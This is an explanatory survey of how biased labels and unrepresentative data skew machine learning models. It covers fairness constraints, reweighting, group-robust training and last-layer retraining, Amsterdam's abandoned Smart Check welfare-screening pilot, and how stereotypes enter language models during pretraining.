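An ordinary model will reject everyone in B, because that contradicts 40 of B's labels, while accepting the people in B who look qualified would contradict 68. Under equal opportunity, however, a model that accepts none of B's positives must accept none of A's either. Rejecting everyone in both groups contradicts 440 labels, while accepting everyone who looks qualified contradicts 148. Accepting everyone who looks qualified also satisfies the rule, since it accepts 90% of the recorded positives in each group (360 of 400 in A and 36 of 40 in B). The bias changed the labels of B's positives at random, so the ones that kept their labels are still a fair sample.

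Blum and Stangl also allow for people missing from the data. Let r be B's share of the population and η the share of people whose appearance is misleading. A true positive in B stays in the data with probability β₊ and a true negative with probability β₋, and the labeller then turns a share ν of the remaining positives into negatives. The rule recovers the best model if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

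(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The top condition means that the best model has fewer mismatches with the recorded labels than a model that rejects everyone, and the bottom condition means that it has fewer than a model that accepts everyone. In the example, their values are 0.584 and 0.824. If B makes up no more than a third of the population and appearances are misleading less than a quarter of the time, both conditions hold unless the bias eliminates all of B's positives or all of its negatives.

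Other repairs are more fragile. Requiring equal selection rates across groups, for example, can fail when people are missing from the data. If half of group B is positive but half of those positives never reach the dataset, a perfect model selects a third of the people recorded in B instead of half, so its selection rates are no longer equal.

Reweighting can correct for missing positives or wrong labels, but not always for missing people and wrong labels together. Suppose a quarter of group A is qualified, and group B has 60 qualified and 180 unqualified people. Data collection misses 120 of B's unqualified people, and a biased labeller marks 30 of its qualified people as negative. B now has 30 positives among 120 people, which is still a quarter. A developer who compares the two groups' positive rates will see nothing to correct, although half of B's qualified people have the wrong label.

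The proof assumes that the two groups are equally qualified, that appearances are equally reliable in both, and that data is unlimited. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) relaxes some of these assumptions. It allows appearances to be more misleading for some people than for others, and extends the result to any kind of data as long as the best model is fair and robust. A developer with only biased records can't check whether that condition holds.

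### Testing against clean labels

Developers often treat fairness and accuracy as a trade-off. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, suspected that the trade-off came from testing against biased labels. They simulated one dataset and built another from the COMPAS records, treating the recorded reoffending labels as true and then adding biased ones. They used the biased labels to train a standard model and three designed to be fairer, including one that used Kamiran and Calders' weights, and tested each model twice.

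The fairer models were sometimes less accurate than the standard model when measured against the biased labels, as earlier studies had found. They were more accurate than it when measured against the clean labels, and their advantage grew with the amount of planted bias.

This result depends on the groups being equally qualified. Wick and colleagues built that condition into the simulated data and created it in the COMPAS data by removing some people. When they kept everyone in the COMPAS data, the recorded reoffending rates differed by race, and enforcing equal selection rates reduced accuracy when the planted label bias was small and improved it only when the bias was large. They acknowledge that the result depends on this assumption and leave developers to decide whether it fits their case.

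Wick and colleagues also planted selection bias by removing positive examples of the disadvantaged group from the training data. The standard model was then unfair to that group, but two of the models meant to be fairer overcorrected and were unfair to the other group. They had equalized the groups' selection rates on the training examples, where a smaller share of the disadvantaged group was qualified than in the population. Wick and colleagues avoided this by having a model equalize the rates on a large set of unlabelled examples, which had no selection bias. This is useful because unlabelled data is often cheap, but the unlabelled set has to resemble the people the model will be used on.

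### Wrong labels and missing people

Ceccon and colleagues planted label bias and under-representation separately, and found that wrong labels usually did more damage. Their results also suggest why the damage varies so much. The table shows how many percentage points more often the model missed positives in the disadvantaged group than in the other. The AUC column shows how well a second model could predict a person's group from the other information about them, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

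| Data and groups | AUC | Original labels | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1.00 | 1 | 9 | 48 | 6 |
| Income, by marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 43 | 63 | 29 |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 16 | 28 | 11 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 | 16 |
| Employment, by race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

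Flipped labels widened the gap between groups most where the model could easily tell the groups apart. In the employment data, the model could not easily distinguish them, so it applied what it had learned from the wrong labels to everyone and missed more positives in the advantaged group too. The gap stayed small because errors rose in both groups, so an auditor who measured only the gap would have overlooked the harm.

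Ceccon and colleagues also argue that a disadvantaged group can be better off left out of the training data than included with biased labels. When 20% of the group's positive labels were flipped, removing the group gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons. This is weak evidence, because the difference was clearly larger than the variation between training runs only for income by marital status. In that dataset, removing the group reduced the gap even with the original labels.

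Collecting more data can worsen bias without anyone noticing. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) studied active learning, in which a program chooses which examples people should label next. Some versions choose examples that should narrow the gap between groups. The researchers used American income records, in which about a third of men but a tenth of women earn more than $50,000, and imagined a developer who uses income as a proxy for what people deserve to earn. To create the "true" labels, they changed randomly chosen women's labels from low to high until the same share of women as men had high labels.

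The program started with ten labelled people and added up to 200 more, using only their recorded incomes. The model was more accurate for women than for men when scored against those records, and the gap shrank as the program added people. When scored against the true labels, it was less accurate for women, and the gap grew. Predicting "low" for every woman matches the records nine times in ten, so the program misidentified women, the disadvantaged group, as needing no help.

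The gap grew partly because the researchers randomly chose which women to change, so no model could have predicted well which ones they were. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with real annotators' labels on 1,471 tweets. For each tweet, they used the label from whichever annotator was most biased against African American English. They treated the labels in the Davidson data as the truth, although Sap and colleagues had found a strong dialect bias in those too. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a measured improvement can be false than of how much harm extra data does.

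### Where the assumptions fail

The assumptions behind these repairs often don't hold for real bias. One assumption is that the groups are equally qualified. Blum and Stangl defend it by pointing to crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates, and drug use is a reasonable example. The assumption fails for the hospital risk score, because Black patients were sicker on average, so equal selection rates would have given them too few places.

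Another assumption is that errors are spread evenly within a group. Annotators' mistakes on tweets in African American English were not random, and many probably involved swear words and reclaimed slurs. A weight based only on dialect would therefore give more importance to harmless tweets that were already labeled correctly and do little about the mislabeled ones. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2023) make the same point about the hospital score in *How to be fair?*. Giving more patients from one group a positive label isn't enough if they are the wrong patients, and it can move the model's predictions further from the truth.

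The developer also has to know which group's labels are sound and how large the true difference between the groups is. Researchers who plant the bias themselves already know both. In practice, the developer has to get this information from a source outside the dataset, such as a survey of drug use or a blood test.

### Images with a shortcut

In other experiments the labels are mostly right, but the model can rely on a shortcut. The usual tests are Sagawa and colleagues' waterbird images, in which the background matches the bird 95% of the time in training, and the CelebA blond-hair task, in which the shortcut is gender. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men and 9,767 non-blond women, so a model can fail on blond men with almost no effect on its overall accuracy.

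Each task has four groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut, and the aim is to raise accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Simple balancing makes the groups count equally, either by deleting examples from the larger groups or by giving more weight to the smaller ones. In the waterbirds task, deletion leaves 56 images in each group, or 224 of the original 4,795. Deletion still did well on both tasks in the comparison by Jain and colleagues.

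Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, keeps all the data and changes what the training tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss in g)

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on a group with 95% of the data and 2.0 on the rest, which averages 0.195. Another model has losses of 0.3 and 0.5, which average 0.31. Ordinary training selects the first model because its average loss is lower, while Group DRO selects the second because its worst loss is 0.5 instead of 2.0. In practice, Group DRO gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with a high loss during training. A large network can memorise every training image, which brings the loss of every group close to zero and leaves no high losses for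 the weights to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to combine the method with stronger limits on memorising, such as stopping the training early.

Group DRO needs to know the group of every training example. JTT, which stands for "just train twice", guesses instead:

1. Train an ordinary model for a short time.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong. With a strong shortcut, many of these are the rare combinations, such as waterbirds on land.
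3. Train a new model from the start, counting the collected examples many times over.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains much less of the network. An image network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer adds them up with different weights to reach a decision. DFR trains the whole network in the ordinary way, then freezes everything except the last layer and refits that layer on a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group.

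*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) lists results for the three methods. The results all come from the paper that introduced DFR and use the same type of network, a ResNet-50.

| Method | Group labels needed for | Part retrained | Waterbirds, worst group | Blond hair, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Validation images | Whole network | 86.7% | 81.1% |
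| Group DRO | Training and validation images | Whole network | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| DFR | Validation images | Last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Ordinary models in the studies described earlier scored 57–60% on waterbirds and about 46% on blond hair, so all three methods made a large difference. The exact gains are uncertain because those models came from other experiments. DFR and Group DRO scored too close together to rank. JTT did worse, but it used less group information than DFR. It uses the group labels of the validation images only to choose its settings, while DFR trains on them.

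JTT and group DRO both rely on correct labels. A sound model's prediction will disagree with a wrong label, so JTT would count the mislabelled example many times. Group DRO has a similar weakness, because a group with many wrong labels keeps a high loss and therefore a high weight. Neither method would be a sensible way to repair a hate-speech detector that performs worst on a dialect annotators misread.

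### What the last layer shows

Refitting the last layer can't add anything to the features. If it raises accuracy on images of waterbirds over land to more than 90%, the frozen layers must already have encoded what the bird looked like. Ordinary training had produced features for both birds and backgrounds, but the last layer gave the background too much weight. For this kind of bias, developers may not need to retrain the whole model or collect thousands of new images.

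However, developers usually start these networks from a version trained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds, so the useful features may have come from there and not from the biased images. A network with very few examples of a group anywhere in its training data might lack the features for that group altogether, as may have happened with darker-skinned women in face analysis. A new last layer would not help in that case.

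*Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that biased networks contain smaller networks that rely less on the shortcut. Its method, BISE, leaves the trained weights unchanged and learns which parts of the network to switch off. As it learns, it gives rare combinations more weight and penalises parts that reveal the shortcut. On CelebA, accuracy on a test set without the shortcut rose from 76.5% to 89.7%, even though the method had removed about two-thirds of the network.

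They also tested BERT, a language model from 2018, on judging whether online comments are toxic. The shortcut in this task is whether a comment mentions a sensitive characteristic such as religion. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.6% to 80.4%, the same as Group DRO's published result and well above JTT's 67.8%. Part of that gain came from using a validation set to choose the best version of the pruned model. The last version scored 67.9%.

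BISE has clear limits. On small images where the type of visual corruption matched the label 99.5% of the time, it was no more accurate than the original network, at about 22%. When the match was 98%, it raised accuracy from 33.4% to 42.8%. It also helped little when there were two shortcuts at once. On digits with a different coloured background on each side, accuracy on images that broke both colour patterns rose only from 5.2% to 7.7%, and then to 13.7% after further training of the remaining parts of the network.

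### When nobody knows the groups

Most of these repairs need someone to name the shortcut and label at least some examples with it. De Moura Matos and colleagues also tried BISE without such labels. They trained a helper model on CelebA for one pass through the data, on the theory that networks learn shortcuts first, and used its predictions as a guess at each person's gender. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 87.5%, nearly as much as with the real gender labels. This is encouraging, but the figure averages only the three best runs, and because it also averages across groups, it could hide low accuracy in one of them.

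Vitry and colleagues went further and repaired a finished model without group labels or any retraining. Their method looks for the shortcut in the model's mistakes:

1. Cut images into patches and use the network's responses to sort them into about ten recurring visual concepts per class, such as "open water" or "feathers".
2. Take images that the model got wrong, and calculate how its internal response would have to change to correct each mistake.
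3. Give a concept a high score if the correction tends to add it when the model has missed a waterbird, and to remove it when the model has mistaken something else for one.
4. Remove the high-scoring concepts from the network's response whenever the model is used.

The third step assumes that a waterbird the model missed still looks like a waterbird, so the image probably lacked water. On waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8%, and overall accuracy also rose. On blond hair, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Removing the same number of concepts at random did not reliably help, so the choice of concepts mattered. The waterbird results come from a smaller network than those in the table above, but both repaired models are so far below DFR's 92.9% and 88.3% that retraining with group labels is clearly better where it is possible.

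The method also showed that a shortcut can be hard to name. For blond hair, it found concepts involving hair length, eye make-up and background colour. Several were related to gender, but none matched it closely. A developer who had balanced the data by gender alone might not have thought to check these concepts.

The method still needs correctly labelled images on which the model makes enough mistakes to study. Removing concepts can also destroy useful information. On coloured digits, where colour was the shortcut, the method correctly identified the colours, but removing them often lowered worst-group accuracy. Vitry and colleagues suspect that the network had mixed colour and shape so closely that removing colour also removed some information about shape. The networks in these tests are also far smaller than the models companies released in 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how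 easily a shortcut could be removed from those models.

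## Amsterdam's welfare check and its reweighted training data

Most tests of reweighting use stored data, so a failed repair harms nobody, but Amsterdam also tested it on new welfare applications. The city's model, Smart Check, scored welfare applicants and picked out applications for further checks. The first version wrongly flagged too many applicants with a migration background. The city reweighted the training data, which nearly closed the gap on past applications. When it tried the reweighted model on new applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often, and the city gave up the project.

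Amsterdam was unusually open about its work. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains how investigative journalists tested the model. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reprints the accompanying magazine story, which includes interviews with Smart Check's builders and opponents.

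### What the city wanted

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators can request bank records, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, sometimes without warning. Harry Bodaar, who advises the city on welfare policy, told journalists that more than half of these investigations find no evidence of wrongdoing.

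The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over caseworkers' first reading of welfare applications. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in more of the cases it did investigate. It also wanted to avoid another scandal like the one over childcare benefits, in which the Dutch government used an algorithm to look for fraud and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

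Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature adds to a score. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

Staff reviewed and decided each flagged application. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, one enforcement officer checked whether the application needed investigating. A second officer investigated it, and an employee from another department made the final decision.

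### Faults in the labels

The training data were about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that staff could interpret this label in different ways. It also seems to have meant something looser than wrongdoing, because more than half of the training cases had a positive label, while Bodaar said that more than half of investigations found nothing. (The two figures may cover different periods.)

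Caseworkers had also chosen whom to investigate, so the city had no outcomes for the people they did not investigate. Bail decisions have the same problem, known as selective labels. If caseworkers tended to overlook a certain kind of error, the model had few examples of it to learn from.

The mix of cases was also unlike the mix of people the model would meet. Over half of the training cases were positive, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will give ordinary applicants scores that are too high. Suppose exactly half of the training cases are positive, 7% of ordinary applicants are, and the two sets are otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 then corresponds to these odds for an ordinary applicant:

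(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

That is a probability of about 9%, so the model would flag many people whose applications were probably fine. The example is only a rough guide because the 7% is the share caseworkers flagged, not the share with something wrong.

### The first test

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, and counted how many did not need investigating.

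The city compared groups by their false positive share, which, unlike the false positive rate, divides the number of people wrongly flagged by the total number of people in the group. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), a guide for the city's developers, notes that this measure is useful when information about the other outcomes is missing. It therefore suits welfare checks, where staff seldom investigate the applications that a model passes. The city also wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and argued that the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency.

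By this measure, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which developers rarely do, and found the opposite pattern, with caseworkers wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

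The model leaned in the opposite direction from the caseworkers whose selections it was trained on, possibly because the caseworkers sent Dutch applicants for investigation on weaker grounds. Suppose they investigate 100 people from each group, and 40 of the Dutch cases and 60 of the others turn out to warrant investigation. A model trained on those cases will learn to associate features common among non-Dutch applicants with a positive label, even if both groups make errors equally often overall. Investigators could also have judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, or those applicants could have made more errors. The training data alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

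### Which examples counted for more

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if it could not correct the bias. It reweighted the training cases according to nationality:

| Label | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy | Higher weight | Lower weight |
| Not investigation-worthy | Lower weight | Higher weight |

The standard reweighting formula shifts the weights in these directions when the non-Western group has the higher positive rate.

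On the earlier applications, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share and also closed the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch nationals. The city's internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. Men remained as likely to be wrongly flagged as before, because the city had not tried to correct any other gap.

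Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children. Parents already had the higher rate, and the city had not checked this group. Smart Check did not use nationality as an input, so reweighting could lower the scores of non-Western applicants only by changing how the 15 features counted for everyone. This could plausibly have raised parents' scores if the model came to rely less on a feature common among non-Western applicants and more on one common among parents, but the journalists did not trace the change to particular features.

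Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of a similar problem. He argued that equalising the results for migrants as a whole would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, and that correcting that gap could leave another among migrant women in certain postcodes. A developer can check only a limited number of these combinations, and each added characteristic leaves fewer people in the group.

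### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the Algorithm Register lists April to July. A flag could now lead to a real investigation of the applicant.

The table shows which group had the larger false positive share at each stage.

| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
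| Original model, earlier applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The city had also wanted the model to reduce investigations, but it flagged more people than caseworkers did and was barely better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council that he was stopping the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. It had expected the model to save €2.4 million a year.

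### Why the bias may have reversed

Overcorrection by the weights could explain the result for nationality, but it cannot by itself explain the reversal for men and women. The same model wrongly flagged men more often on the earlier applications and women more often in the pilot. The reweighting happened before both tests, so something else must have changed between them, such as the applicants or the way staff judged them, or the difference was chance.

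With 1,600 applications, the gap between women and men could well be due to chance. Suppose, hypothetically, that the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a share about 22% higher for women. If the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least this large would still occur about 15% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the figure would be about 4%. A 22% gap can therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence, depending on how many people the model flagged. Chance is a less plausible explanation for two reversals at once, although the results for sex and nationality come from the same applicants and are not fully independent.

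The applicants may also have changed. The earlier applications came from a period that included pandemic restrictions, and the pilot took place more than a year later. By then, a feature such as the size of someone's assets could have been related to errors in a different way. Weights chosen to balance the old cases won't necessarily balance a new mix of people.

Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low, which fits the high share of positives in the training data. Raising it would have been an easy way to reduce investigations. The journalists do not think the low threshold readily explains the direction of the bias. Still, it could have contributed, because a low threshold flags many borderline applications, and the mix of groups may differ between those and high-scoring applications.

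Unreliable labels could have affected the pilot results as well as the training. Staff decided which flags were false, using a category the city considered subjective. If they cleared Dutch applicants more readily than others with similar paperwork, the records would show more false positives among Dutch applicants. The pilot results were skewed in the same directions as the caseworkers' own mistakes, which may be a coincidence or mean that staff judgements shaped both.

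The only firm conclusion is that a balanced result on old applications did not carry over to new ones. The most likely reasons seem to be that there were too few applications and that the mix of applicants had changed, but the published evidence is not enough to confirm this. A longer trial would have helped, but it would also have put more people through needless checks.

The journalists' audit has limits too. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals for each group. The journalists had to trust those totals, though they saw no sign of tampering. The city could not recreate its original split of the data into training and test cases. Its figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its own bias report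 by more than rounding error, although they led to the same broad conclusions.

### Why the fairness measures disagreed

Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

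The first three suggest that the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants. The last suggests the reverse, because flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong.

The measures conflict because the groups had different recorded rates of cases worth investigating. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of sound applications, which is 53% (13.70 / 25.86) for Dutch applicants and 40% (17.68 / 43.88) for the others. The remaining 47% and 60% had positive labels. Both figures are far above the 7% whom caseworkers flagged, so the cases used for these measures were probably closer to the training data than to ordinary applications.

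All four measures are connected:

false positive share = false positive rate × share of sound applications = false discovery rate × selection rate

If the city lowers the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch figure of 13.70%, their false positive rate will be 13.70 / 0.403 = 34%, still well above the Dutch rate of 26%. An honest non-Dutch applicant would then be more likely than an honest Dutch applicant to be investigated needlessly. If the city equalises the false positive rates instead, the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants falls to 10.4%, below the Dutch 13.7%. Both measures can be equal only if the groups have the same share of sound applications or the model makes no false positives.

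The city could go further and equalise both the selection rate and the false positive share, which would make the false discovery rates match too. But the false positive rates would still differ, and the model would flag only 35% of the non-Dutch cases labelled investigation-worthy, compared with 44% of the Dutch ones.

After the actual reweighting, the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, as one would expect if the model had stopped flagging the weaker non-Dutch cases, because the remaining flags in that group would more often be right. The formula rules out equality on every measure when recorded rates differ, but a model that makes fewer mistakes about everyone can narrow several gaps at once. The journalists therefore slightly overstate the problem when they compare it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. However,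 reweighting the same 3,400 cases gave Smart Check no new information that would help it make fewer mistakes.

The calculation also depends on the labels being correct. If investigators labeled non-Dutch applicants positive too readily, some of the "correct" flags in that group were false positives, and the true gap was wider than any of the last three measures suggests. The true rates might even be equal in both groups, and then much of the conflict between measures would come from the labels.

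These measures also can't establish whether a system is lawful. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, explains that a neutral rule that particularly disadvantages a protected group can still be legal if the organisation using it has a legitimate aim and the rule is a suitable and necessary way to achieve it. Weerts concludes that measurements and technical repairs are never enough to detect or prevent discrimination, partly because the harm depends on what happens to the people a model selects and whether they can challenge the decision.

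### Managers and welfare recipients

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had seen the balanced results as a reason to go ahead. After the pilot, he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. But he and others on the project did not think this was necessarily a reason to abandon the model, and wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and improve it. Bodaar, however, told the journalists that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, and that starting with such a complicated system had perhaps been a mistake.

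The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed the experiment since the city presented it in 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer features and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It thought that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system.

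That description seems unfair to the council. Its objection about proportion did not depend on whether the model was biased, so no change to the training data could have answered it. The council's suspicion was fairly typical of people who depend on benefits. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slow human decision and a faster AI decision with more wrongful rejections. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than others to choose the AI. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust in AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

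The strongest argument on the managers' side is that the bias continued after the city stopped Smart Check. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on it, pointed out that the city was choosing to return to caseworkers who also made more mistakes with some groups than with others. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, agreed that the existing system discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. De Zwart would have preferred the city to build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A mistake by such a system would usually do less harm than a needless investigation.

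### Legal duties and random checks

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will make some of Amsterdam's work compulsory. Developers of high-risk systems must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also examine the data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act's high-risk list, Annex III, includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, so it would probably have covered Smart Check. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the same date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also extends the legal basis for processing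 personal data to detect bias. Ceccon and colleagues complain that the law leaves developers to work out what counts as sufficient effort.

A better source of labels would have helped Amsterdam more than reweighting the training data again. The city's 2024 draft letter to its council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, proposed adding random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias affects enforcement. The letter does not mention Smart Check, but random checks would address one of the model's main faults, because caseworkers would no longer determine whose outcomes the city learns. Investigators would still have to judge each case consistently.

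Random checks also have drawbacks. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, checking 1,000 applicants at random would find about 30 cases, too few to compare groups precisely, and would put about 970 honest ones through an investigation.

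## Language models: bias from web text and from human ratings

A large language model learns in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in trillions of words of text, mostly from the web. The label for each prediction is the word the writer actually used next. In post-training, developers train the model on example answers and on preference labels, which record which of two or more answers a rater preferred. The model can pick up stereotypes from the web text and raters' tastes from the preference labels. Repeating pretraining is extremely expensive, so developers make most of their corrections in post-training.

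### How early stereotypes appear

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. One of the tests, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,677 pairs of sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. A score of 50% should mean that the model favors neither kind of sentence.

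The table follows OLMo 2 1B, an open model with one billion parameters.

| Point in training | Share of pretraining completed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 46.1% |
| 10,000 steps | 0.5% | 54.9% |
| 40,000 steps | 2.1% | 58.4% |
| 130,000 steps | 6.8% | 58.1% |
| End of pretraining | 100% | 59.7% |
| After post-training | 100% | 59.7% |

Yahia and colleagues conclude that the model acquired its bias in the first 6.8% of pretraining, and most of the rise came even sooner. Each score has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the small later changes could be noise. Some categories changed more after pretraining, with race falling from 59.5% to 56.3% and nationality rising from 53.2% to 57.9%, but these scores are less certain because they are based on fewer pairs.

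The researchers also looked inside three small models before and after post-training. They scrambled the words that named a group, which weakened the stereotyped preference, then restored the model's internal signals one position at a time to see where the preference came back. The preference came back in much the same places in both versions. Signals copied from the post-trained version worked about as well in the original as the original's own signals, and vice versa. This is good evidence that post-training left the mechanisms behind these preferences in place, at least in models of this size.

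None of the models in the study had more than 13 billion parameters, and the benchmarks also have problems. Before training, OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotype in only 20.7% of the pairs about religion. Its parameters were still random and it had learned nothing about religion, so the figure must come from how the sentences are built, which makes 50% a poor baseline for that category. By the end of pretraining the score had more than doubled to 43.2%, which the benchmark still counts as leaning against stereotypes.

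*Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 inventory of pitfalls in tests like these, one of which is confusing stereotypes about Norwegian people with statements about Norwegian salmon. The scores also measure the probability a model assigns to ready-made sentences, which may differ from what it writes for users. Yahia and colleagues also tried a multiple-choice test, but the smaller models each tended to choose one letter whatever the question, which can make a biased model look neutral.

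### Words that occur together

A model that predicts words has to learn which ones go together, and stereotypes are partly a matter of which words go together. Yahia and colleagues measured this with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) · P(v)) ]

P(u) and P(v) are how often each word appears in the training text, and P(u, v) is how often they appear within 40 words of each other. If the words are unrelated, the PMI is zero. Suppose "lazy" appears near "Italy" twice as often as expected by chance, and "diligent" half as often. The two PMIs are 1 and −1, and the difference of 2 measures how much more strongly "Italy" is associated with "lazy" than with "diligent" in the text.

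The researchers calculated this difference for each test sentence and compared it with the model's preference, controlling for sentence length and word frequency. Before training, the two were unrelated. From step 2,000 onwards, in both OLMo 2 and an older model, Pythia, the model's preference tended to be more stereotyped for sentences with a more stereotyped association in the text. This relationship strengthened while the models were learning to predict ordinary text.

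This fits what Brunet and colleagues found in word embeddings, which are built from similar counts. It is still only a correlation, because Yahia's team did not remove the word pairs to see whether the bias went away. Brunet's team did remove articles from the training data and retrain.

### Changing the pretraining text

Changing the training text to repair bias can lower some bias scores and raise others. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their mix of training data. On the study's two main benchmarks, removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Removing FLAN, a collection of written tasks and answers, lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score and raised the score for stereotypes about physical appearance. A quality filter that kept the top 10% of documents raised the overall score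 by 3.7 points in one collection and lowered it by 1.85 in another.

Many of these differences may be noise. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared ten smaller models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training data. The models' overall CrowS-Pairs scores varied by 3.9 points and their scores for physical appearance by 19.4. Since the comparison of recipes used one model per recipe, a difference of two or three points is weak evidence that the data changed the score. Yahia and colleagues argue that effective repairs must happen during pretraining, but their results don't show which change to make.

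Udagawa and colleagues, at IBM, tried a more targeted correction on sentences from Common Crawl, the web archive that supplies much of the text for pretraining. Their program works in three steps:

1. Find sentences that contain one of 97 words for groups of people, such as "Asian" or "blind", and discard other uses of the word, such as "Asian cuisine" or "blind date".
2. Classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative towards the group.
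3. Delete negative sentences at random until they make up at most 1% of the sentences about each group.

After this, "terrorist" appeared 46% as often as before in sentences about Arab people, and "assaults" appeared 26% as often. "Supremacist" appeared 19% as often as before in sentences about white people, the racial group that the original text described negatively most often. Positive associations, such as "hospitality" for Arab people, stayed the same or rose slightly.

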